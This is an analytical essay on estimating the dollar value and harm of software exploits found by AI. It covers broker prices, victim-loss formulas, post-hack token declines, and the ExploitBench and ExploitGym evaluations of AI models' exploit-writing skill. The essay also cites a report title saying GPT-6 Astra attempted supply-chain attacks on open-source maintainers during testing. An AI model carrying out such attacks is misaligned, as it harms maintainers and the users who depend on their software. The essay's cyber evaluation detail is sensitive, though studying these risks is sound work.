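Multiplying a list price by a large number of AI finds doesn't give their total value. A list price is what a broker might pay for the next exploit, given how few it expects to see. At $500,000 each, 2,000 serious flaws come to $1 billion, but nobody has offered to buy 2,000 at that price. Using that total is the same mistake as valuing a billion newly created tokens at the price of the last token sold.

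The known budgets are far too small to buy 2,000 exploits at $500,000 each. Ellis puts Crowdfense's purchasing programme at $30 million. Together with the NSA's $25.1 million for 2013, that would buy about 110. Other buyers exist, but a supply of 2,000 would still force sellers to compete on price.

Buyers also gain little from owning several exploits that do the same job. A customer who can already break into a program may want a second exploit as a spare, but is unlikely to want a thousandth. Suppose the first is worth $500,000 and each further one is worth half as much as the one before. Then 1,000 exploits for the same program are worth just under $1 million in total, whereas multiplying the value of the first by 1,000 would give $500 million.

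Exploits found by AI may also stay useful for less time than list prices imply. If one system finds 1,000 flaws in a program, a similar system may be able to find many of them too. If that cut the average life from 6.9 years to three months, and prices fell in proportion, the first exploit would be worth about $24,000 and all 1,000 together about $48,000. These numbers are illustrative, and Crowdfense's published prices have shown no such fall. But Crowdfense lists prices only for single exploits that pass its tests, not for a thousand sold at once.

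Multiplying the number of flaws by the value of one exploit doesn't work for defenders either. Attackers had probably never found most of the 2,000 flaws, so repairing them all does not cost attackers $1 billion worth of exploits. If attackers held exploits for 20 of the flaws, each worth $513,000 to its holder, the repairs would destroy about $10 million worth of working exploits. The other 1,980 repairs would still prevent future exploits, and their value depends on how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

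## From an exploit to the losses of its victims

A working exploit does no damage until somebody uses it, and the damage then depends on who is still running the faulty software. For one flaw over one year,

expected loss = systems exposed × share unpatched × chance of attack × chance of success × loss per victim

*Systems exposed* are the machines that run the software and that an attacker can reach. The *share unpatched* is measured when attackers arrive, so for a zero-day it is 100 per cent. The *chance of attack* is the chance that an attacker picks a given unpatched machine.

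### Multiplying five guesses

The table applies the formula to an imaginary flaw, already disclosed, in a program that companies use to exchange files.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exposed | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share unpatched | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of attack | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Loss per victim | $20,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
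| **Number of victims** | 50 | 1,200 | 28,800 |
| **Total loss** | $1 million | $72 million | $5.2 billion |

Every guess is within a factor of three of the middle value for its factor, yet the highest total is about 5,200 times the lowest. Better data on one factor helps only a little. If an internet scan established that 100,000 systems were exposed, the highest total would still be about 1,300 times the lowest.

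The total reaches either extreme only if all five guesses are wrong in the same direction. Suppose that the errors are independent, that each factor has a 90 per cent chance of lying between its low and high values, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The total then has a 90 per cent chance of falling between about $10 million and $510 million. The average total is about $147 million, twice the middle estimate, because the worst outcomes are much larger than the rest.

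But the factors are probably not independent. Attackers prefer software that is widespread and easy to break into, so high values for exposure, attack and success tend to occur together, which widens the range. Other links narrow the range, because mass attacks make the news and prompt owners to patch. An attacker who hits 28,800 companies instead of 50 will also probably reach many small ones with less to lose.

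### How often attackers use a flaw

The example also assumes that attackers use the flaw. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited. If the $72 million estimate applied to every exploited flaw, the expected loss from a randomly chosen new flaw would be about $167,000.

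Attackers are more likely to exploit serious flaws, so that average is too low for them. Google rated 75 of the exploited flaws as high risk. Disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). If they rose steadily, there were about 1,900 over the eight months, and attackers used roughly one in 25. That rate may be too high if Google raises a flaw's rating once it sees an attack. Both rates may also be too low, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed and because attackers had had little time to use the flaws disclosed in August.

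Zero-days have increased more slowly than exploitation as a whole. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 zero-days used by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The monthly average for zero-days rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, while the average for all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18. By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to seven, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the total increase.

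August also raised the zero-day average considerably. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days that month, which implies nine or ten a month before then. Google warns that software makers' disclosure schedules and single attack campaigns can easily shift such small monthly counts.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the modest rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find important ones in large numbers, or attackers may be finding them and hiding their use. He considers the second less likely because so many defenders are also searching with AI. Google's figures can't show which explanation is right because they include only detected zero-days. Charrier and colleagues expect an undercount for network equipment in particular, because most of it can't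 run the usual monitoring software.

A count of zero-days is also a poor guide to losses. Google linked only nine of the 90 zero-days in 2025 to groups that were probably or certainly after money. It linked more to surveillance companies and their customers than to government spies, and the harm to a journalist whose phone those customers read has no obvious dollar value. Yet one zero-day can affect many companies. Criminals were exploiting a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations, by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. In late September, they began sending extortion emails to executives at many organisations.

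In May 2026, Google linked a criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* says the exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

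The group planned to use the exploit on many targets at once. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that extortionists have to keep changing targets, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long, so they do best to use it quickly. Google and the tool's maker disclosed the flaw before the campaign began. The losses this prevented are unknown and depended partly on how many passwords the group had.

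A flaw that AI finds for defenders can also lead to losses. Hacktron's AI agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets companies' staff and technicians control machines from a distance. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week, stealing data and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. Losses from such a flaw depend far more on the share of systems still unpatched in the first few days than on the share a month later.

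### Why victims lose more than attackers gain

A ransomware victim's losses can quickly exceed the attacker's revenue. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models attacks on companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, in which the criminals seek an average ransom of about $100,000. A company with yearly revenue of $25 million takes in about $480,000 a week. If an attack stops all its sales for one week, the company loses revenue worth nearly five times that ransom, before any repair costs. It loses those sales even if it refuses to pay and the attacker earns nothing.

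Lost sales are only partly a loss to the whole economy. Some customers wait until the company reopens, and others buy from a competitor, whose gain offsets part of the victim's loss. Competitors also gain when a company loses its customers' trust. Repair work and destroyed data, by contrast, are losses to the whole economy. Anyone giving an estimate therefore has to specify whether it covers the victim's losses or those of the whole economy.

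Some attackers cause losses without trying to profit from them. In June 2017, NotPetya spread through corporate networks worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). It looked like ransomware, but its makers designed it so that nobody could recover the encrypted files. The American, British and EU governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. Any ransom that victims paid would be useless for estimating the harm.

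NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. A month earlier, the WannaCry ransomware had used the same exploit to infect more than 200,000 machines in over 150 countries. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry crashed about 10,000 factory computers at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC because they ran an unpatched version of Windows. The losses from these attacks differed enormously and depended heavily on which malware the attackers combined with EternalBlue and which networks it reached, so no single damage figure fits the exploit.

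Even a company adding up its own losses may be able to give only a range. The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro put its losses from an attack at 650 to 750 million kroner (about $67–84 million) in its 2019 annual report.

On a blockchain, one firm's loss can destroy value in others that rely on it. Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs* describes the collapse in November 2025 of deUSD, a token meant to hold its value at one dollar. Its issuer, Elixir, had placed about 65 per cent of the token's backing with Stream Finance, which then disclosed a $93 million loss tied to an outside fund manager. Even if Elixir had lost everything it placed with Stream, about 35 cents of backing per dollar should have remained, but deUSD lost more than 97 per cent of its value as redemptions stopped and holders rushed to sell. Stream's loss did not come from an exploit, but a theft of the same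 size could have had the same effect.

### What happens to a token after a hack

Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programmes for blockchain projects, also tried to measure these wider losses systematically. It collected 191 publicly known hacks from 2024 and 2025, in which attackers stole $4.67 billion. For 82 projects with their own token, it compared the price on the day of the hack with prices at five later points. The median token was down about 10 per cent after two days and 61 per cent after six months. In Immunefi's earlier study of hacks from 2021 to 2023, the median six-month fall was 53 per cent.

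The six-month results probably cover fewer than 82 tokens. Immunefi reports that six months after the hack, 56.5 per cent of tokens had lost more than half their value, 14.5 per cent had lost more than 90 per cent, and 83.9 per cent were still below their price on the day of the hack. No whole number of tokens out of 82 gives 56.5 per cent, but all three percentages fit a total of 62. Some hacks may have been too recent to have six months of prices. If the missing tokens had instead stopped trading, the true median fall would be larger than reported.

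Immunefi also claims that the decline speeds up after about six months of falling prices, but its own figures suggest that it slows within that period. After three months, 47.3 per cent of tokens had lost more than half their value, so the median fall was just under 50 per cent. A token that follows the median drops from $100 to about $51 in the first three months and to $39 in the next three, losing about half its value and then about a quarter of what remained.

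A larger problem is that Immunefi has no comparison group. It acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of a hack from wider market falls or a project's other troubles. It argues that hacks are the main cause because the pattern holds across 82 tokens, in both rising and falling markets. But many small tokens might lose most of their value in six months without a hack. Suppose similar unhacked tokens fell by 40 per cent over the same months. A dollar invested in them would have fallen to 60 cents, against 39 cents for the hacked token, so the hack would have reduced the token's value by 35 per cent, from 60 cents to 39. If the similar tokens also fell by 61 per cent, the hack would account for none of the loss.

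The two-day fall is better evidence of a hack's effect because other events have less time to affect the price, though it misses any damage that emerges slowly. For a project whose tokens were worth $100 million before the hack, the two-day figure implies a loss of $10 million and the six-month figure $61 million. Both are losses on paper, since holders could not all have sold at the old price. Adding either one to the amount stolen could count some of the same money twice, because part of the price fall may reflect the theft.

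Immunefi's headline estimate, that a hacked project should expect to lose about $25 million, has a different weakness. It is close to the average theft of $24.5 million, but the median was $2.2 million. The $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit made up 32 per cent of the two-year total, and the five largest thefts made up 62 per cent. Without those five, the average falls to about $9.5 million.

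Immunefi sells protection against hacks, so it gains when projects believe hacks are ruinous, and its study ends by recommending audits and well-funded bounties. This is a reason to compare the hacked tokens with unhacked ones before relying on the 61 per cent figure, though it doesn't make the price data wrong.

### Incident costs with no stable average

Losses from attacks on ordinary software are just as uneven. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concluded that losses from cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020 generally follow distributions with an infinite mean, whatever the victim's industry.

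If losses have an infinite mean, the average loss in a sample tends to grow as the sample does. In the simplest heavy-tailed model, the chance that a loss exceeds some large amount *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 0.8, losses ten times as large are only 6.3 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the expected total as the step below it, and the sum grows without limit. With 100 times as many incidents, the average loss would typically be about three times as high.

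Real losses have a limit, since a victim can't lose more than everything it has. But if α is below 1, the average depends on where that limit lies, and the data contain almost no incidents near it. The study estimated α from the largest losses in each group and found values below 1, which it describes as a threat to the insurability of cyber risk. An insurer that bases its premiums on the average of past claims would probably charge too little.

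Other researchers have found less extreme tails. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) summarises earlier work in which the sizes of data breaches fitted a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its average is finite. Breach size and cost are different quantities, so both findings may be right. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) recommends extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest observations separately so that the many small ones don't determine the curve.

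No statistical method can make up for the lack of data on disasters that haven't happened yet. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far.

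### Missing reports and dominant answers

Many incidents never enter the data. Murray and colleagues note that companies may keep quiet to protect their reputations and can't report attacks they haven't detected, while attackers mostly reveal their successes.

If large incidents are more likely to become public than small ones, the reported average loss is too high and the reported total too low. Suppose 1,000 companies lose $10,000 each and ten lose $10 million each. The true total is $110 million and the true average about $109,000. If half of the large losses become public but only 1 per cent of the small ones, the public record contains 15 incidents with a total loss of $50.1 million. The reported average is then $3.3 million, about 30 times the true average, and the reported total is less than half the true total.

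Surveys can reach victims who never reported an attack, but a few answers can dominate the result. Suppose researchers survey 5,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, so each respondent stands for 40,000 people. If 50 of them lost $500 each, the national estimate is $1 billion. If one of the 50 mistakenly writes $50,000 instead, the error adds nearly $2 billion and almost triples the estimate. Such mistakes tend to push the estimate up, because nobody can report a loss below zero and most people correctly report no loss. A larger survey gives each answer less weight but also collects more wrong answers, so researchers have to check the largest answers individually.

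A survey can also underestimate losses. If one person in 100,000 suffers a ruinous loss, a survey of 5,000 people will usually include no such victims.

*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 estimates of the yearly global cost of cybercrime, ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It notes that security companies have a commercial reason to publish high figures. The report's own estimate draws on three sources.

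| Component | Source | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | An American academic survey, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | A British government survey, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Defence | Global spending on cybersecurity | About $100 billion |

The total is about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is much narrower than a thousandfold disagreement, but the estimate assumes that two rich countries are representative of the rest of the world. It also excludes losses from stolen business secrets and damaged reputations.

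The width of the interval matters for AI policy. GovAI points out that if AI raised cybercrime by 20 per cent, the added damage would be about $100 billion a year, enough to reach thresholds at which some AI companies say they would take further precautions. But the data are too incomplete to detect such a rise directly. An increase from $500 billion to $600 billion would be well within the uncertainty about the starting figure.

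### Modelling the added loss from AI

Since loss data can't show the effect of AI directly, several groups have asked experts to estimate it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing so with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Murray and colleagues, eight of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, used the same tool to build nine models, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Each model calculates

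yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data, and multiplying the probabilities of completing each one. They first estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and case studies. Then they estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks come from two benchmarks, *BountyBench* and Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles). They could not rank the *BountyBench* tasks by bounty, because larger bounties didn't reliably mean harder tasks.

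Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for ten factors at five levels of AI capability. They discussed the results and then revised their estimates. This took too long to repeat for the other eight models, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts instead. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly losses, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

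The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. Systems that could solve every task in the two benchmarks raised it considerably further. No single factor consistently drove the increase. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In the ransomware model, the result depends heavily on who supplies the estimates. The human experts estimated an increase in total loss that was in places more than ten times the language model's estimate. Their probabilities differed from the language model's by only 6 per cent on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70 per cent lower, the total would fall by a factor of 37.

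The experts' distribution was also so skewed that its average lay above the range containing the middle half of the results. In a log-normal distribution, that happens only if the top of the 90 per cent interval is at least 85 times the bottom. The actual distribution may not be log-normal, but the comparison suggests how little the average alone conveys. Experts who disagreed with the group also did not always give wider ranges to allow for being wrong.

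In the two other models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. Murray and colleagues offer two reasons: the language model thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and it gave narrower ranges than the ones used for the world without AI. Narrower ranges can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the models calculate the average as

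average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a lowest value of zero, a best guess of $1 million and a highest value of $20 million. The average is $4 million. If the estimates with AI are $0.5 million, $1.2 million and $2 million, the best guess rises by 20 per cent but the average falls by 70 per cent, to about $1.2 million. AI can therefore appear to reduce damage only because the highest value was set less cautiously.

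The models leave out how defenders would respond. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the project, objected that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and that victims who lost enough money would improve their defences. The reply accepted the point but doubted that asking experts for the total loss directly would work better, because experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. Breaking the problem into steps at least shows where they disagree, but it also lets small errors multiply, as in the file-exchange example.

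GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) addresses a narrower question. A *worm* is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. According to the report, the main obstacle to building one is obtaining an exploit that needs no action by the victim, gives extensive control and works against widely used software. It then analyzes a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits.

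The answers came from historical cases, a model of attackers' ability and willingness, and a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters. When respondents assumed the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The report concludes that the added damage would plausibly run to billions a year. The survey answers suggest the high end of the billions, since a two- to fivefold rise to $20 billion would add $10 billion to $16 billion.

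These estimates assume that AI has given a quarter of moderately skilled attackers this ability, but the report doesn't claim that this has already happened. They also come from a small sample, and the full version of GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* dates the survey to 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos. Newer models mainly affect how likely the assumption is to come true. If it does, the damage depends more on how many machines remain unpatched and how well their owners can recover, and tests of AI models don't measure either.

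## What dollar values say about an AI system's offensive capability

GovAI's worm estimates assume that AI has made some attackers more skilled. Dollar totals from tests are one kind of evidence about skill, but people also cite them to show that attacks have become profitable or that the world faces more harm. These claims depend on different quantities.

### Skill, profit and harm

If a new model takes $10 million in simulation from a set of smart contracts and an older model takes $1 million from the same set, the new model is better at robbing smart contracts, provided both had the same prices, tools and number of tries. Bounty totals can support the same kind of claim, and so can discovery costs if both models search for the same flaws. Broker prices and victim losses are almost useless for judging skill, because an exploit sells for the same price and does the same damage whether a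 model or a person wrote it.

To show that attacks are profitable, one has to subtract the costs from the attacker's revenue, or from the realised price if the attacker sells the exploit. Suppose a thief earns $10 million using a new model, ten times as much as with its predecessor, but has to scan 200,000 contracts at $60 each to find the vulnerable ones. The search costs $12 million, so the thief loses $2 million. If each scan cost $6 instead, the thief would make a profit of $8.8 million on the same revenue.

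A claim about harm has to be based on victims' losses, minus what they would have lost anyway. Real attackers exploited every contract in SCONE-bench, so an AI agent that got there first would have added little harm. Harm can also occur without profit, as the NotPetya attack showed.

### Two tests that use no dollars

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the vulnerable code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, but no working exploit. It has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action.

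The test software checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent's input reaches the faulty code. In the second, the input triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program. In the third, the agent gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such flaws. In the fourth, the agent gets outside the sandbox, and in the top tier it redirects the program or runs code of its choice. The tests run with all the defences of an ordinary release switched on. The grader runs each submission on untouched copies of V8 and sets random challenges that change between rounds, so no person or AI model has to judge the result.

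Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns rather than spending because prices differ about tenfold among the models they tested, and a spending limit would penalise the more expensive models.

With three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18. No other model did so on any flaw, although GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. Cheng and colleagues count 21 successes for Mythos Preview because they include a second set of runs, in which the test software sometimes prompted the model to continue or wrap up. Those runs alone produced 16 successes.

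*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more software with a simpler score. It contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to develop it into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret string that only such code can read. An AI judge then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. By default, the researchers withhold the patch and switch off several standard defences.

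Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Wang and colleagues then repeated every successful case with the defences on. The seven models' successes fell from 369 to 69, including 45 by Mythos Preview and 21 by GPT-5.5.

### How the gap between two models changes

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 took both of these tests and the May 2026 smart-contract test, so the two models can be compared in dollars and in tasks.

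| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue from 12 contracts | $35 million | about $20 million | 1.75 |
| ExploitBench: reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| ExploitBench: triggered the flaw | 37 | 24 | 1.5 |
| ExploitBench: some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |
| ExploitBench: ran its own code | 18 | 0 | none |
| ExploitGym: used the intended flaw | 157 | 7 | 22 |
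| ExploitGym: used any flaw | 226 | 9 | 25 |
| ExploitGym: intended flaw, defences on | 45 | 0 | none |

Attributing the $20 million to Opus 4.7 is an inference. Cheng and colleagues don't name the second-best model, but Opus 4.7 is the most likely candidate because it was the only other model to exploit the Truebit contract. If a different model came second, the revenue gap between the top model and Opus 4.7 is wider than the table shows.

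Mythos Preview looks equal to Opus 4.7, somewhat better, or more than 20 times as good, depending on the row. The ratio depends heavily on how hard the test is, so a claim that one model is "22 times as capable" as another would mostly reflect the test's difficulty. The ratio is small when the weaker model can do most of the tasks, because the stronger one can't score much higher, and it becomes enormous when nearly all the tasks are just beyond the weaker model.

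Effort also affects the ExploitGym gap. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often labelled a flaw unexploitable and stopped. Its runs lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, which had twice as many successes. A more persistent user might have got more successes from Opus 4.7. Time limits also affect the strongest models' results. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 added almost none after the first 30 minutes.

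GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 took about 1.3 times as much money as Opus 4.7 in Huang and colleagues' smart-contract test, but succeeded 17 times as often on ExploitGym.

### Choosing between dollars and tasks

One clear advantage of dollar values is that they measure how fully an agent uses a flaw, as the FPC contract showed. ExploitBench can't measure this because it ends a run as soon as the agent executes its own code.

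A dollar total also ignores distinctions that don't matter to a thief, such as which flaw an agent used. ExploitGym counts a break-in only if the agent used the intended flaw, which excluded 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Often the agents had noticed a more powerful flaw nearby. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these break-ins, since a fair comparison requires the same target, but an attacker could use them just as well. Counting them shrinks Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 31 per cent to 8 per cent.

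Dollars are also easier for policymakers to understand than a score of 157 out of 898. But policymakers may compare a simulated $35 million with actual thefts or victims' losses, which are different quantities.

One advantage of counting completed tasks is that the score doesn't depend on the price of ether or the contents of a contract. No single flaw can dominate the score, because each makes up 2.4 per cent of ExploitBench and 0.1 per cent of ExploitGym. The sampling error is also easy to estimate. If the flaws were a random sample, Mythos Preview's success rate would be 17.5 per cent on ExploitGym, give or take 2.5 percentage points, and 44 per cent on ExploitBench, give or take 15.

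Graded tasks also reveal a model's progress before it can produce an exploit worth money. Neither Opus 4.7 nor Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 produced a complete V8 exploit, so both would have earned nothing from a buyer of finished exploits. But Opus 4.7 reached the middle tier on 12 flaws and Haiku 4.5 on none. Dollar totals alone would not show that Opus 4.7 was much closer to succeeding.

Converting the ExploitBench results to dollars adds little except the choice of price list. Lee and Brumley note that Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the flaws tested against the version of V8 then in use. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 18 successes are worth $180,000. At Crowdfense's top price for a Chrome exploit, $1.5 million, they would be worth $27 million, or 150 times as much for the same work. The higher figure is wrong because running code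 inside V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer.

The main weakness of counting is that it gives every task equal weight. An exploit for an obscure library counts as much as one for the Linux kernel, though Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits especially strong evidence of skill. Mythos Preview leads overall, but it exploited only 12 kernel flaws, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. Scores also depend on how researchers run the models. On ExploitBench, with the extra prompts, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16.

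Success on a fixed set of tasks is better evidence for ranking models than a dollar total. Dollar totals are more useful for checking whether an agent that can break in also takes all the money it can reach, as long as the models being compared attack the same target.

### Newer models and ageing tests

Task scores also become less informative over time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Write-ups of the older flaws are public, so the model may have learned from them, though the newer flaws may also be harder. ExploitBench supplies the flaws, their patches and debugging tools, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can find such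 flaws itself.

A benchmark can also keep its name while the test conditions change. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that it scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* had earlier reported a score of 39.5 per cent for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. Yet according to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Cyber does better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.5-Cyber. All three reports can be correct only if OpenAI changed the time limit, the tools, the scoring or something else between announcements.

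Comparing models under the same conditions is more informative. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol using the same test software. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. All three figures come from OpenAI, which sells access to the model.

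The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* says the work cost $1.2 million and attributes the figure to TechCrunch. If that covers the whole effort, each working exploit cost about $1,270.

### What AI adds

The *marginal value* of an AI system to an attacker is the gain over what the attacker could already do with hired experts, older tools or stolen passwords. It can be much smaller than the value of the attack.

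Suppose an exploit would earn an attacker $100,000, and writing it would cost $30,000 with a human expert or $2,000 with a model. The model adds $28,000 to the attacker's profit, but the victims lose nothing extra because the attack would have happened anyway. If the exploit would earn only $20,000, nobody would have hired the expert, so the model adds $18,000 to the attacker's profit and creates a new victim. The model therefore causes more additional harm in the second case, even though the theft is smaller. If a stolen password costing $50 would have given the same access, the model's marginal value is zero in both cases.

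An attacker's alternative may also be another AI model. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks on ExploitGym, including 56 that no other model solved, so an attacker who already had the other models would have gained about a third of its successes. In the smart-contract test, such an attacker would have gained at most $15 million of the $35 million, because the next-best model could take the rest. These figures may be too high, since the other models might have succeeded with more attempts.

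AI sometimes improves on an attack that people can already carry out. One of the V8 flaws had a public exploit that worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee and the earlier exploit's author had discussed and dismissed as too complex. If the old exploit worked half the time and an attacker had only one chance to use it, the new one would roughly double the expected revenue, so about half of the new exploit's value would be marginal.

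### Google DeepMind's search for falling costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their evaluation on what AI adds. They argue that the main danger is a steep drop in the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them.

One framework for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities starts with a set of typical attacks, such as phishing and ransomware, based partly on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's goal, and uses incident data and expert interviews to identify the stages that hold attackers back most. It then tests a model on tasks from those stages. The proposed measures include how long the model takes compared with a person, how often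 it succeeds, how much its user needs to know and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The aim is to combine these measures into a "cost differential score" for each model.

Rodriguez and colleagues liken their approach to tracking inflation through the price of a basket of goods. If phishing makes up 60 per cent of attackers' spending and zero-day attacks make up 10 per cent, a model that halves the cost of zero-day attacks lowers the index of attack costs by 5 per cent. A model that cuts the cost of phishing by a fifth lowers it by 12 per cent. A model that writes convincing phishing emails could therefore matter more than one that writes more impressive exploits.

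This is a better way to study marginal value than adding up the proceeds of successful exploits, but it is hard to do. The paper's results, for the now outdated Gemini 2.0 Flash, are mostly success rates. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a success rate of 40 per cent on tasks such as avoiding detection and about 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. Turning those rates into savings would require knowing what a skilled person charges for the same work and what each failure costs. The index also doesn't measure how many more attacks there would be if attacks got cheaper.

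### How developers set cyber thresholds

AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

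The framework uses dollars only to define severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also tests marginal value by requiring the harm to be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

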